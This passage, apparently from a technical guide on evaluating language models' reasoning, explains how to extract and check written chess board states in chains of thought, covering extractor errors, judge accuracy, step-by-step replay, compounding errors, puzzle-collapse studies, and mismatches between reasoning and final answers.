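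Bhat and colleagues also analysed which extraction errors do harm. Under their assumptions, steering the model never does harm as long as the extractor never mistakes a correct state for a violation, even if it sometimes misses real violations. When it misses one, the model continues as it would have without steering, but a false alarm can cause steering to introduce an error into a correct chain.

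When the aim is to measure the model, both kinds of extractor error distort the result, and most of the reported errors can be false alarms if real errors are rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 states, of which 100 are wrong. The extractor's mistakes hide 5 of these and make 2% of the 9,900 correct states look wrong. The checker then reports 95 + 198 = 293 errors, nearly three times the true number.

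*VeryTrace* and *interwhen* both feed errors back to the model. An evaluator measuring how well the model tracks states unaided should use the extraction and the checks but switch off the feedback.

### Rules for unclear cases

The evaluator should fix the rules for awkward passages before looking at any scores. These would work for chess:

| What the chain contains | Rule |
|---|---|
| A draft that the model withdraws ("h3. No, f3") | Score the replacement, and keep the draft in a separate count of withdrawn states. |
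| Two different states for one ply, neither withdrawn | Count the ply as wrong. |
| The same state written in two ways | Normalise both and count the state once. |
| No state for one of the moves | Record that state as missing, and compare the next one with the true state for its own ply. |
| Only part of the board | Check the part that the model wrote and mark the rest as unknown. |
| "The knight is now on f3" | Check f3 after the ply the chain has reached, but do not count this as a complete state. |
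| "If the knight were on f3" | Leave it out, because the model has not claimed it. |

If the extractor numbers the states in order, one skipped move causes every later state to be mislabeled. Suppose a model writes correct states for every ply from 1 to 10 except ply 3. The extractor then labels the state after ply 4 as ply 3, the state after ply 5 as ply 4, and so on. The comparison produces seven false errors, and ply 10 appears to be missing instead of ply 3.

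The text of a move does not always show which ply it belongs to. In the eight-ply rook manoeuvre, Black plays g8f6 on both ply 2 and ply 6, so the extractor needs the ply number or the surrounding moves to tell them apart.

Partial states are risky because many programs expect a full FEN and may fill in missing fields with defaults. The program would then check castling rights or counters that it supplied itself. In the example at the start of this section, the checker can compare the four fields in the FEN, but it should mark both counters as unknown.

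### Missing states and wrong states

A model that writes nothing after ply 3 has not made the same mistake as one that puts the knight on h3. Let $n$ be the number of plies, $k$ the number for which the chain contains a complete state, and $c$ the number of those states that are correct. The evaluator should report

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy of written states} = \frac{c}{k}.$$

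Suppose one model writes all ten states and gets nine right, while another writes only three and gets all three right. The second has higher accuracy, 100% against 90%, but its coverage is 30%, and how it would have done on the other seven states is unknown. Partial claims, such as "the knight is now on f3", can be counted separately.

Treating missing values as errors can be just as misleading. One response in *ENGTRACE* simplified the formula for a fluid's vorticity (a measure of its local rotation) before putting in any numbers, and got the correct answer of 3.9. It therefore never wrote two of the three intermediate values in the reference solution, and it scored 1/3 for coverage even though its derivation was valid.

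Missing output can also change a ranking. GLM-5.3 came seventh of eleven on final answers in *ENGTRACE*, partly because 99 of its responses were still empty when it reached the output limit. It came first when Gull and colleagues counted only responses with a readable answer. Both rankings are valid, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used.

The evaluator should count a malformed state as wrong. If a FEN string has a row with nine squares, for example, the model did write a state, but the state is invalid. The evaluator should keep a separate count of passages that the extractor could not read, because the extractor may be at fault.

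### When only a summary is available

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to rewrite a long chain as a short solution, leaving out failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the original model overturned. A second model then looks for the first wrong step in the summary. The summary is much easier to judge than a rambling chain, and the second model doesn't have to deal with withdrawn drafts.

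In a check of written states, however, a summariser that shortens "h3. No, f3" to "f3" makes it impossible to count the errors the model withdrew. It could also correct an error that the model left uncorrected. Wu and colleagues could go back to the original chains, which a user who gets only a provider's summary doesn't have.

A user who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning can still compare the states in it with the true states and with the submitted answer. However, the summariser may have introduced a wrong state or left out one that was in the original chain.

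The user could ask the model to write a FEN after each move in its visible response. That gives the checker a complete list, but the model may have worked out the answer in its hidden reasoning and written the list afterwards. Users can turn off hidden reasoning in some models, which puts all the working in the response but also changes the model's performance. GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% on *ENGTRACE* with reasoning on and 85.2% with it off. On a smaller set of problems, turning reasoning on also roughly halved the share of its correct answers that contained a suspect calculation. The working shown with reasoning off is therefore a poor substitute for the model's hidden chain.

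### Auditing the extractor by hand

An extractor should be tested separately, on chains that were not used to write its rules or prompt. Two people should read each chain without seeing the true states or the extractor's output. For every state the chain describes, they record the ply, the fields and whether the state is asserted, withdrawn or hypothetical. They then settle their disagreements and compare their list with the extractor's.

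The comparison gives the share of written states that the extractor found and the share of its output that was really in the text. These shares can hide two kinds of error, so the comparison should also count the wrong states that the extractor corrected, which make the model look better than it is, and the correct states that it recorded wrongly, which make the model look worse.

A random sample may contain very few wrong states, so it helps to read all the states the checker rejected, or a large sample of them, along with a random sample of those it passed. The evaluator must then weight the two groups by their true sizes when estimating the overall error rate.

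Errors cluster within chains because one numbering mistake can make every later state wrong, so the sample should come from many chains. Even if 300 independent states contain no extraction errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual 95% limit of $3/n$.

The evaluator can also plant errors, for example by moving one piece in a written FEN. A good extractor returns the altered board. Gull and colleagues ran a similar test on the model that decides whether a response contains a given intermediate value. They multiplied 88 true values by 1.37 and asked the model whether the responses contained the resulting false values. The model never marked a false value as present, but it labeled 22 of them unnecessary for the solution. Gull and colleagues therefore gave no credit for values labeled unnecessary.

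### How well do judges find errors?

When no program can compute the correct states, evaluators often use a judge. The judge may be a general language model with a grading prompt or a *process reward model*, which is a model trained to score each step of a solution.

Gull and colleagues compared several methods on 300 responses from five models. Three experts labelled every step. The responses with correct final answers contained 178 incorrect steps, of which 175 were calculation errors. The table shows how often each method was right when it flagged a step as wrong.

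| Method | Flags that were real errors, all responses | Flags that were real errors, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Program that recomputes the arithmetic | 87% | 82% |
| Language model that sees the reference steps | 64% | 47% (7 of 15) |
| Best process reward model | 54% | 25% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the language model, which was given only the steps the program had not flagged. Even so, three out of four of the reward model's flags in correct answers were false alarms.

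The arithmetic program had a different weakness. It found only 43% of the incorrect steps behind correct answers. It can recompute only the calculations it parses, which averaged 3 to 10 per response depending on the model, so it can't check the values in the rest.

Step matching pairs each step with one in the reference solution by numbers and wording, and a panel of language models judges some of the steps left over. It did badly, agreeing with the experts on 75% of final answers when partly correct answers were excluded, compared with 99% for a program that only checked the answer. Replacing the judges with models from other companies made almost no difference. Searching for the known intermediate values worked much better. The experts credited 93% of the values this search credited, and it found 92% of the values the experts had marked as present.

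Gull and colleagues also planted errors in sound responses and showed the altered steps to four language models, along with the correct solution. When the error was one changed digit in an intermediate value, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro each caught 43 of 60 errors, and Grok 4.6 caught 52. None flagged an unaltered step as wrong. A program that compares two normalised FENs always catches a one-character difference, provided it has the FEN the model actually wrote.

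In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether judges notice a flawed derivation when its result is correct. They used university-level science and engineering problems. In a preliminary sample, 17% of all responses reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. For the benchmark, they chose 2,530 solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had judged inconsistently across eight attempts. Experts then labelled each solution twice, once for the final answer alone and once for the answer and derivation together.

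| Judge | Agreement on the final answer | Agreement on answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained for grading | 88.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | 91.8% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 91.5% | 88.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined score. These figures overstate how well the judges evaluate derivations, because a wrong final answer alone determines the combined verdict. However, Wang and colleagues deliberately chose solutions that were hard to judge, and newer models presumably detect more errors.

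Results for process reward models also depend heavily on the test. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B correctly separated sound from faulty solutions 91% of the time on an older benchmark but only 63% on their harder one. It had no access to the reference answers on either benchmark.

*VeryTrace* compares judges and programs more directly. Zhong and colleagues replaced the system's program checks with a language model and left the rest unchanged. The success rate on the planning tasks rose from 98% to 99% in small worlds, but fell from 91% to 84% in medium ones and from 82% to 77% in large ones. The program checks seem to matter more when the plan is longer.

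If an exact checker is available, a language model should therefore only read the states. Asking it whether they are right adds errors that the program would not make. A language-model judge is still useful for checking the reasons given between states, which an exact comparison ignores. In one of the responses with planted errors, the text defined a channel's hydraulic radius as perimeter divided by area, the inverse of the correct formula, but the numbers below it correctly divided the area by the perimeter. Every program check in *ENGTRACE* passed this response. The four judges caught some of these misstated rules, but none caught more than 22 of 60.

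## Replaying the steps and finding the first error

Once the extractor has produced a list of written states, a short program can check them by replaying the game. It makes two comparisons after every ply. The *global check* compares the written state with the true state after that move. The *local check* takes the state the model wrote one ply earlier, right or wrong, applies the move to it by the rules, and compares the result with what the model wrote next. With $\hat{s}_t$ for the written state after ply $t$, a step passes if

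$$\text{global: } \hat{s}_t = s_t, \qquad \text{local: } \hat{s}_t = T(\hat{s}_{t-1}, m_t).$$

The global check tests whether the model's board is correct, while the local check tests whether the model applied this move correctly to the board it had written down before the move.

### The replay procedure

1. Load the true starting state $s_0$. If the model restated the starting position in its chain, compare the two and record any difference as an error at ply 0. Use the model's version as $\hat{s}_0$, or the true one if the model wrote none.
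2. Apply the next move $m_t$ to the true state. If the rules forbid it, stop, because the test item itself is faulty.
3. Look up the written state for this ply. If there is none, record it as missing and return to step 2.
4. Run the global check by normalising the written state and the true state and comparing them.
5. Run the local check by applying the move to the model's previous written state and comparing the result with the new one. If the model skipped some plies, apply all the moves since its last written state.
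6. If the rules forbid a move in the model's previous state, record the local result as undefined.
7. Keep the written state as the starting point for the next local check, even if it is wrong, and return to step 2.
8. After the last move, report the first ply that failed the global check, the squares or fields that were wrong there, and the number of plies that passed and failed each check.

Step 7 is easy to get wrong. If a program restores the true state after each error, its local check duplicates the global check, because applying the move to the true state gives the next true state. A malformed FEN fails both checks and leaves the next local check undefined, because a program can't load the FEN.

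If the model wrote a state for every ply, the first state that fails the global check also fails the local check, because the previous written state was correct and both checks compare the new state with the same board. The checker can then trace the first error to a single move. If some states are missing, it can only narrow the error down to the moves since the previous written state.

### A knight on two squares

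In the eight plies e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, f1b5, a7a6, b5c6 and d7c6, Black's knight goes to c6 on ply 4, White's bishop captures it on ply 7, and a black pawn captures the bishop on ply 8. Suppose the model gets the first three states right. At ply 4 it puts the knight on c6 but doesn't remove it from b8, so Black has a knight on both squares. It then applies the other four moves correctly.

The model's FEN differs from the true one only in the top row of the board, so the table shows just that row from the model's FEN.

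| Ply | Move | True FEN | Model's top row | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e2e4 | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1` | `rnbqkbnr` | pass | pass |
| 2 | e7e5 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq e6 0 2` | `rnbqkbnr` | pass | pass |
| 3 | g1f3 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` | `rnbqkbnr` | pass | pass |
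| 4 | b8c6 | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3` | `rnbqkbnr` | fail | fail |
| 5 | f1b5 | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3` | `rnbqkbnr` | fail | pass |
| 6 | a7a6 | `r1bqkbnr/1ppp1ppp/p1n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 4` | `rnbqkbnr` | fail | pass |
| 7 | b5c6 | `r1bqkbnr/1ppp1ppp/p1B5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 0 4` | `rnbqkbnr` | fail | pass |
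| 8 | d7c6 | `r1bqkbnr/1pp2ppp/p1p5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 0 5` | `rnbqkbnr` | fail | pass |

One of the eight steps fails locally and five fail globally. The model made one mistake, but most of its states are wrong, so either count alone gives a poor idea of what happened.

The final FEN is also wrong. But if the question were what stands on c6, the model's answer, "a black pawn", would be correct. A grader would notice the error only if the question depended on b8, such as how many knights Black has left.

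The position after ply 4 is impossible in chess because Black has 17 pieces. Some chess programs won't load such positions. To give a result for ply 5, the local check needs a program that can apply a move to an impossible board.

### When the model's position does not allow the move

Suppose the same game continues for two more plies, in which White castles with e1g1 and Black plays a8b8. The rook can move to b8 in the true position because the square is empty, but in the model's position Black's own knight occupies it. The move is therefore illegal in the model's position, and the local check has nothing to compare with.

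A step can be undefined only after an earlier error, because every move in the prompt is legal in the true position. The checker has therefore already found the first error, and the global check can continue as usual. The checker should count undefined steps separately from local passes and failures.

A programmer might instead force the move by moving whatever is on the start square to the end square. Here the rook would replace the extra knight, making the board correct again. If the model writes the correct board after a8b8, it may have noticed its mistake, or it may simply have moved the rook onto the knight's square. We can't tell which from the states alone, so "undefined" is the safer label.

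### Repairs

Now suppose the model again duplicates the knight at ply 4, but writes the fully correct FEN at ply 6. The global check passes at ply 6, but the local check fails because playing a7a6 on the model's previous board leaves a knight on b8, and the model's new board doesn't have one there. Plies 7 and 8 pass both checks.

The chain now has local failures at plies 4 and 6. A checker that counted each one as an error would penalise the model once for making the mistake and again for fixing it. It should use both results to label the step:

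| Global check | Local check | Label |
|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | correct |
| fail | fail | new error |
| fail | pass | inherited error |
| pass | fail | repair |

A partial repair also fails both checks. If the model had two squares wrong and fixed one of them, the step would be misclassified in the table as a new error. Comparing which squares are wrong before and after the move will identify the repair.

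Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used similar labels earlier in *Faith and Fate*, which compared models' working on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem with the correct intermediate values. A *local error* is a wrong computation on correct inputs, a *propagation error* is a correct computation on wrong inputs, and a *restoration error* is a correct value from a wrong computation. They had no label for a wrong computation on wrong inputs that gives a wrong value. In GPT-4 and a specially trained GPT-3, propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones.

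Restoration errors were common in the logic puzzles and the optimisation problem. Dziri and colleagues took them as a sign of memorisation, because the model produced a correct value that did not follow from its own working. The label "repair" likewise records only that the state became correct again, not why. A sentence such as "wait, the knight has left b8" is better evidence that the model noticed the error.

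Errors can also disappear without the model repairing them. If the model writes a black bishop on c6 at ply 4 instead of a knight, plies 4 to 6 fail the global check. At ply 7 White captures the piece on c6. Applying that move correctly removes the error from the model's board, and both checks pass from then on. A chain can therefore end in a correct state after several wrong ones.

### How errors compound

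If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never repairs an error, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 15 steps without error 86% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. The chance of a flawless run drops below one half after about $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps.

| Accuracy per step | 15 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of runs fail |
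|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 86% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the manageable length by ten, even though the gain looks tiny on a short test. Here $p$ must be local accuracy, because global accuracy already includes inherited errors and using it would count them twice.

Both assumptions behind the formula can be wrong. Suppose 100 chains of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total, which is 99% accuracy per step. If the errors are independent, about 37 chains have none. If one error tends to cause others, the same 100 errors might all be in 10 chains, leaving 90 flawless. If every chain makes one error, at the same difficult move, no chain is flawless.

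Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and every total had one right value. "Step accuracy" is a local check, because it counts an update as correct if the model applied it correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. "Task accuracy" requires every step so far to be right.

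All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step when they answered without a chain of thought. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate can't explain the result.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the more mistakes the models made next. They call this effect *self-conditioning*, and it violates the assumption that errors are independent.

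Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers. This result may not apply to chess, where a model usually has to read its last written state to work out the next one.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. This test checked only the final total, so some runs may have contained errors that the model later corrected.

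Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that $p^n$ fits badly. They ran about 200,000 prompts on eight deterministic tasks, including adding numbers and reversing lists. In their account, small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that weighs earlier tokens, and the output goes wrong when the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable quantities: a noise rate $r$ and a number $q$ of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For $q = 2$ it reduces to

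$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. Accuracy stays close to 100% for a while and then drops quickly. If a model with this curve gets 37% of its runs right at length 100, it gets 84% right at length 50 and practically all of them at length 15. The independent-error formula would give about 60% and 86%. A perfect score on 15 plies would then say very little about 100.

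The curve matched most of Raju and Netrapalli's data but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model switched methods as the numbers got longer, and the curve did fit once they prescribed a method. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause.

The assumption that models never repair errors also matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a step turns a right state into a wrong one, and $c$ now the chance that a step turns a wrong state back into a right one. In a simple version of an argument by Dziri and colleagues, the probability $s_n$ that the state after step $n$ is right follows

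$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

which settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. With a 1% error rate and a 5% repair rate, the state after 100 steps is right 83% of the time. Only 37% of the chains are flawless throughout, exactly as before, so repairs can open a wide gap between the two figures.

Dziri and colleagues assumed that recovery happens only by luck and is therefore very rare. That assumption was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, models trained to reason at length recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models, but that ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark.

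### Apple's puzzle experiments

The best-known use of step-by-step replay came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves.
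- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The models had to choose the moves but didn't have to write down the states, so each puzzle's simulator computed the states and checked whether every move was legal. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked that the pegs existed, that the starting peg held at least one disk, that the named disk was on top, and that the disk wouldn't land on a smaller one. The simulator then compared the final state with the goal. For a failed solution, it recorded the first bad move and the type of failure.

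The team also used a program to search Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning chains for lists of moves, using patterns such as "moves =" and nested brackets. The program removed comments and duplicates, recorded how far into the chain each list appeared, and sent every list to the simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early, then went on to try wrong ones. On harder puzzles, correct solutions came later, after several failures, and beyond a certain puzzle size the chains contained no correct solutions.

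Accuracy on the final answers fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when they included a solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models' main difficulty can't have been finding a strategy.

The positions of the first errors, unlike the accuracy figures alone, help show how the error rate per move changes with puzzle size. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first bad move at around move 40. With five disks, which need 31 moves, it was nearly perfect. If it had made one error per 40 moves in both cases, it would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. Its chance of a mistake on each move must therefore have been much higher in the larger puzzle.

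The team also found it strange that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. This is less surprising for individual runs, because a model with a constant 1% error rate per move would fail within its first 50 moves about 40% of the time and get through 100 moves 37% of the time. With 25 runs per puzzle size, averages are more informative than single examples.

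### Replies and replications

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued within days that the experiments had mostly measured limits on output. The reply, which Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed to runs in which a model stopped partway through a long Hanoi solution and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer short. A grader that marks such an answer wrong treats a decision to stop as a failure to reason. In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

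Output limits can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full 12-disk solution, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Yet most models failed before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar point in a revised version of their paper, which dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. A checker that records the type of failure can also distinguish an illegal move at move 40 from a correct list that stops there.

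Asking a model for a program doesn't test whether it can carry out the steps. Code for the Tower of Hanoi is all over the internet, and a model can reproduce it without being able to work through 32,767 moves itself.

Lawsen's other objection was right. The original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and the models got zero for failing to solve them. The Apple team removed these cases and noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Anyone building a checker can avoid this problem by running a solver on every puzzle before giving it to a model. The problem can't arise if the moves come from a legal chess game.

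Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which further weakens the output-limit explanation. Two copies of the model working together did worse, rarely making illegal moves but often going back and forth between the same positions. A simulator that only checks legality would accept every move in such a loop, so it also needs to check for repeated states.

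The River Crossing results were very different. On the solvable puzzles, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is a poor guide to difficulty here. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The 100-pair solution therefore takes 197 crossings but almost no reasoning, because it repeats the same round trip until everyone is across.

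Newer models can handle larger problems, but they still have limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and found sharp drops in performance, often of more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. But *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems. The paper distinguishes *simulation*, in which the model tracks what is true after each step, from *scripting*, in which it follows a fixed recipe such as unstacking everything first. Either can produce a legal sequence of moves, so such a sequence is weaker evidence of state tracking than a list of correct written states. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra.

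### Choosing the wrong move or updating the state wrongly

A list of moves doesn't show whether the model knew the puzzle's state and chose a bad move, or had the state wrong. To distinguish these errors, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, asked models to write each move together with the state it produced. They also put the best strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The checker can then test separately whether the move was right and whether the written state follows from the move the model actually chose.

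OpenAI's o4-mini mostly chose wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but in Checkers Jumping it mostly chose right moves and then wrote the wrong state. Its typical mistake there was to omit one checker from a long row of identical letters, which left the board one square too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker. The states in the Tower of Hanoi are presumably easier to copy because every disk has its own number.

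These errors were also very unevenly spread across steps. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models one state at a time and asked for a single move and the next state, repeating each step 25 or 50 times. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but with 12 or more checkers per side, o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 began doing so at 15 per side. Different models mostly had trouble with different steps, so the difficulty isn't simply a property of the puzzle.

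Voting doesn't help with such steps. If a model gives the same wrong state more than half the time, taking more samples makes that state more likely to win the vote. The model also can't detect the error at later steps, because its input contains only the current state.

The method in *LEAD* accepts a step if repeated answers agree. Otherwise, the model plans eight steps ahead from both the current state and the previous one, and the system takes a vote over those plans. With 12 checkers per side, o4-mini completed 0% of the puzzles one step at a time, 16% with voting and 56% with this method. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 checkers per side, which take 323 moves.

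Looking ahead helped partly because some steps were easier in the middle of a longer answer. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step in the 15-checker puzzle right 50% of the time when it began at that step, 74% when it began one step earlier, and 100% when it began two or three steps earlier. Its own correct working made the next step easier. Sinha and colleagues saw the opposite effect when the history contained wrong answers.

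An evaluator can run the same comparison in chess by giving the model the true position before each ply and asking only for the position after it. If the model is more accurate this way than in its own chains, its earlier writing is causing errors, and if it is less accurate, that writing is helping. Sorting the first errors by type of move would show whether they cluster on certain types, such as castling or captures. The prompt supplies the moves, so the errors can't come from choosing them.

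Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the squares to prevent the copying errors, but they didn't test this. With FEN's digits, a model doesn't have to copy long rows of blanks, but it does have to do a little arithmetic. When a knight lands in the middle of an empty row, `8` must change to something like `5N2`. A mistake there can put the knight on the wrong square or leave the row with seven or nine squares.

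## Comparing the reasoning with the submitted answer

Replaying the moves grades the chain but not the answer the model submits after it. To include the answer, the evaluator can record three yes-or-no results for each item:

- Is every written state right, by the global check?
- Does the last written state agree with the submitted answer?
- Is the submitted answer correct?

A program can work out all three without anyone having to judge what the chain concluded. Let $g(s)$ be the answer to the question in state $s$, such as the square of a particular knight, and let $a$ be the model's submitted answer. After the last ply $n$, the answer agrees with the chain if $a = g(\hat{s}_n)$, and it is correct if $a = g(s_n)$.

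### The six possible outcomes

Three yes-or-no results give eight combinations, but two of them can't occur if the chain contains a state for every ply and the question has one right answer. If every written state is right, then $\hat{s}_n = s_n$, and $g$ gives the same answer for both. The submitted answer then can't agree with the last state and be wrong, or disagree with it and be correct. If a program reports either combination, there is a bug in the extractor, the answer parser or the answer key.

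Both conditions matter. If the question asks for any legal move, a model can choose e2e4 in its chain but submit d2d4, and both moves will be correct. If the chain skips some plies, the evaluator can't tell whether every state was right.

The table lists the other six combinations. The last column gives invented counts for a test of 1,000 items.

| Written states | Last state and answer | Answer | What happened | Items |
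|---|---|---|---|---|
| all right | agree | correct | The model tracked the game and submitted the result. | 800 |
| all right | disagree | wrong | Something went wrong after the last state. | 20 |
| some wrong | agree | correct | The error had gone by the last ply, or the question didn't depend on it. | 60 |
| some wrong | agree | wrong | An error in the states reached the answer. | 80 |
| some wrong | disagree | correct | The last state gives a wrong answer, but the model submitted the right one. | 25 |
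| some wrong | disagree | wrong | The last state gives the right answer or a different wrong one. | 15 |

The 60 items in the third row include chains like the one with the duplicated black knight, whose error had no bearing on the question. The number of items in this row depends heavily on the question. For example, if it asks for the complete FEN, the last state has to be entirely right for the answer to be correct.

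Harmless errors like these are common in ordinary prose reasoning. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that 79.6% of the errors in reasoning models' chains of thought had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct. A list of board states has fewer dead ends, since each state is normally the starting point for the next.

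In some of the 15 items in the last row, the last state gives the right answer, and in others it gives a wrong answer different from the submitted one. The second case is impossible when a question has only two possible answers, but it can occur when the answer is one of 64 squares, so the checker should report $g(\hat{s}_n)$ as well as the three results.

### Five percentages from 1,000 items

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
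|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | (800 + 60 + 25) / 1,000 | 88.5% |
| Fully correct chains | (800 + 20) / 1,000 | 82% |
| Disagreement between last state and answer | (20 + 25 + 15) / 1,000 | 6% |
| Wrong chains among correct answers | (60 + 25) / 885 | 9.6% |
| Correct answers among wrong chains | (60 + 25) / 180 | 47.2% |

Here a "wrong chain" is one with at least one wrong state.

Checking agreement alone would miss most of the mistakes, because 80 of the 115 wrong answers agree with the last state in their chains. Disagreement is still a useful sign of error. Of the 60 answers that disagree with their chains, 35 are wrong (58%), compared with 80 of the 940 that agree (8.5%).

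Real models show a similar pattern. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from about 65,000 responses to multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, and had a language model pick the option that the remaining text supported. Across the six models they tested, that option differed from the submitted answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of all English responses, but in 3.4% to 12.9% of those with wrong answers. In Korean, the ranges were 8.5% to 13.3% for all responses and 18% to 28% for those with wrong answers.

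These rates are rough. On the 24 responses where two human annotators agreed, the judging model picked the same answer only 15 times. Ovalle and colleagues also translated the responses into English before judging them, so some of the disagreement in Korean may come from the translation.

### Two ratios with the same numerator

The last two percentages in the table both count the 85 items with a wrong chain and a correct answer. Wang and colleagues, who trained small models on arithmetic modulo 97, call them *reasoning inconsistency ratios* and define them as

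$$\text{RIR}_1 = \frac{\text{wrong chain and correct answer}}{\text{wrong chain}}, \qquad \text{RIR}_2 = \frac{\text{wrong chain and correct answer}}{\text{correct answer}}.$$

In the example, $\text{RIR}_1$ is 47.2% and $\text{RIR}_2$ is 9.6%. A developer can use $\text{RIR}_1$ to see how often the model still gets the right answer after its chain has gone wrong. $\text{RIR}_2$ is the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning, so it is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to trust the working behind a correct answer. Reporting that "47% of correct answers had faulty reasoning" would overstate that share almost fivefold.

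The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a better model writes 980 fully correct chains with correct answers, and 18 of its 20 wrong chains also end in a correct answer. $\text{RIR}_2$ falls from 9.6% to 1.8%, but $\text{RIR}_1$ rises to 90%. Wang and colleagues treat a higher value of either ratio as a sign of more unfaithful reasoning, so by $\text{RIR}_1$ this model looks far worse than the first. Its few remaining errors may simply be on squares the questions don't ask about.

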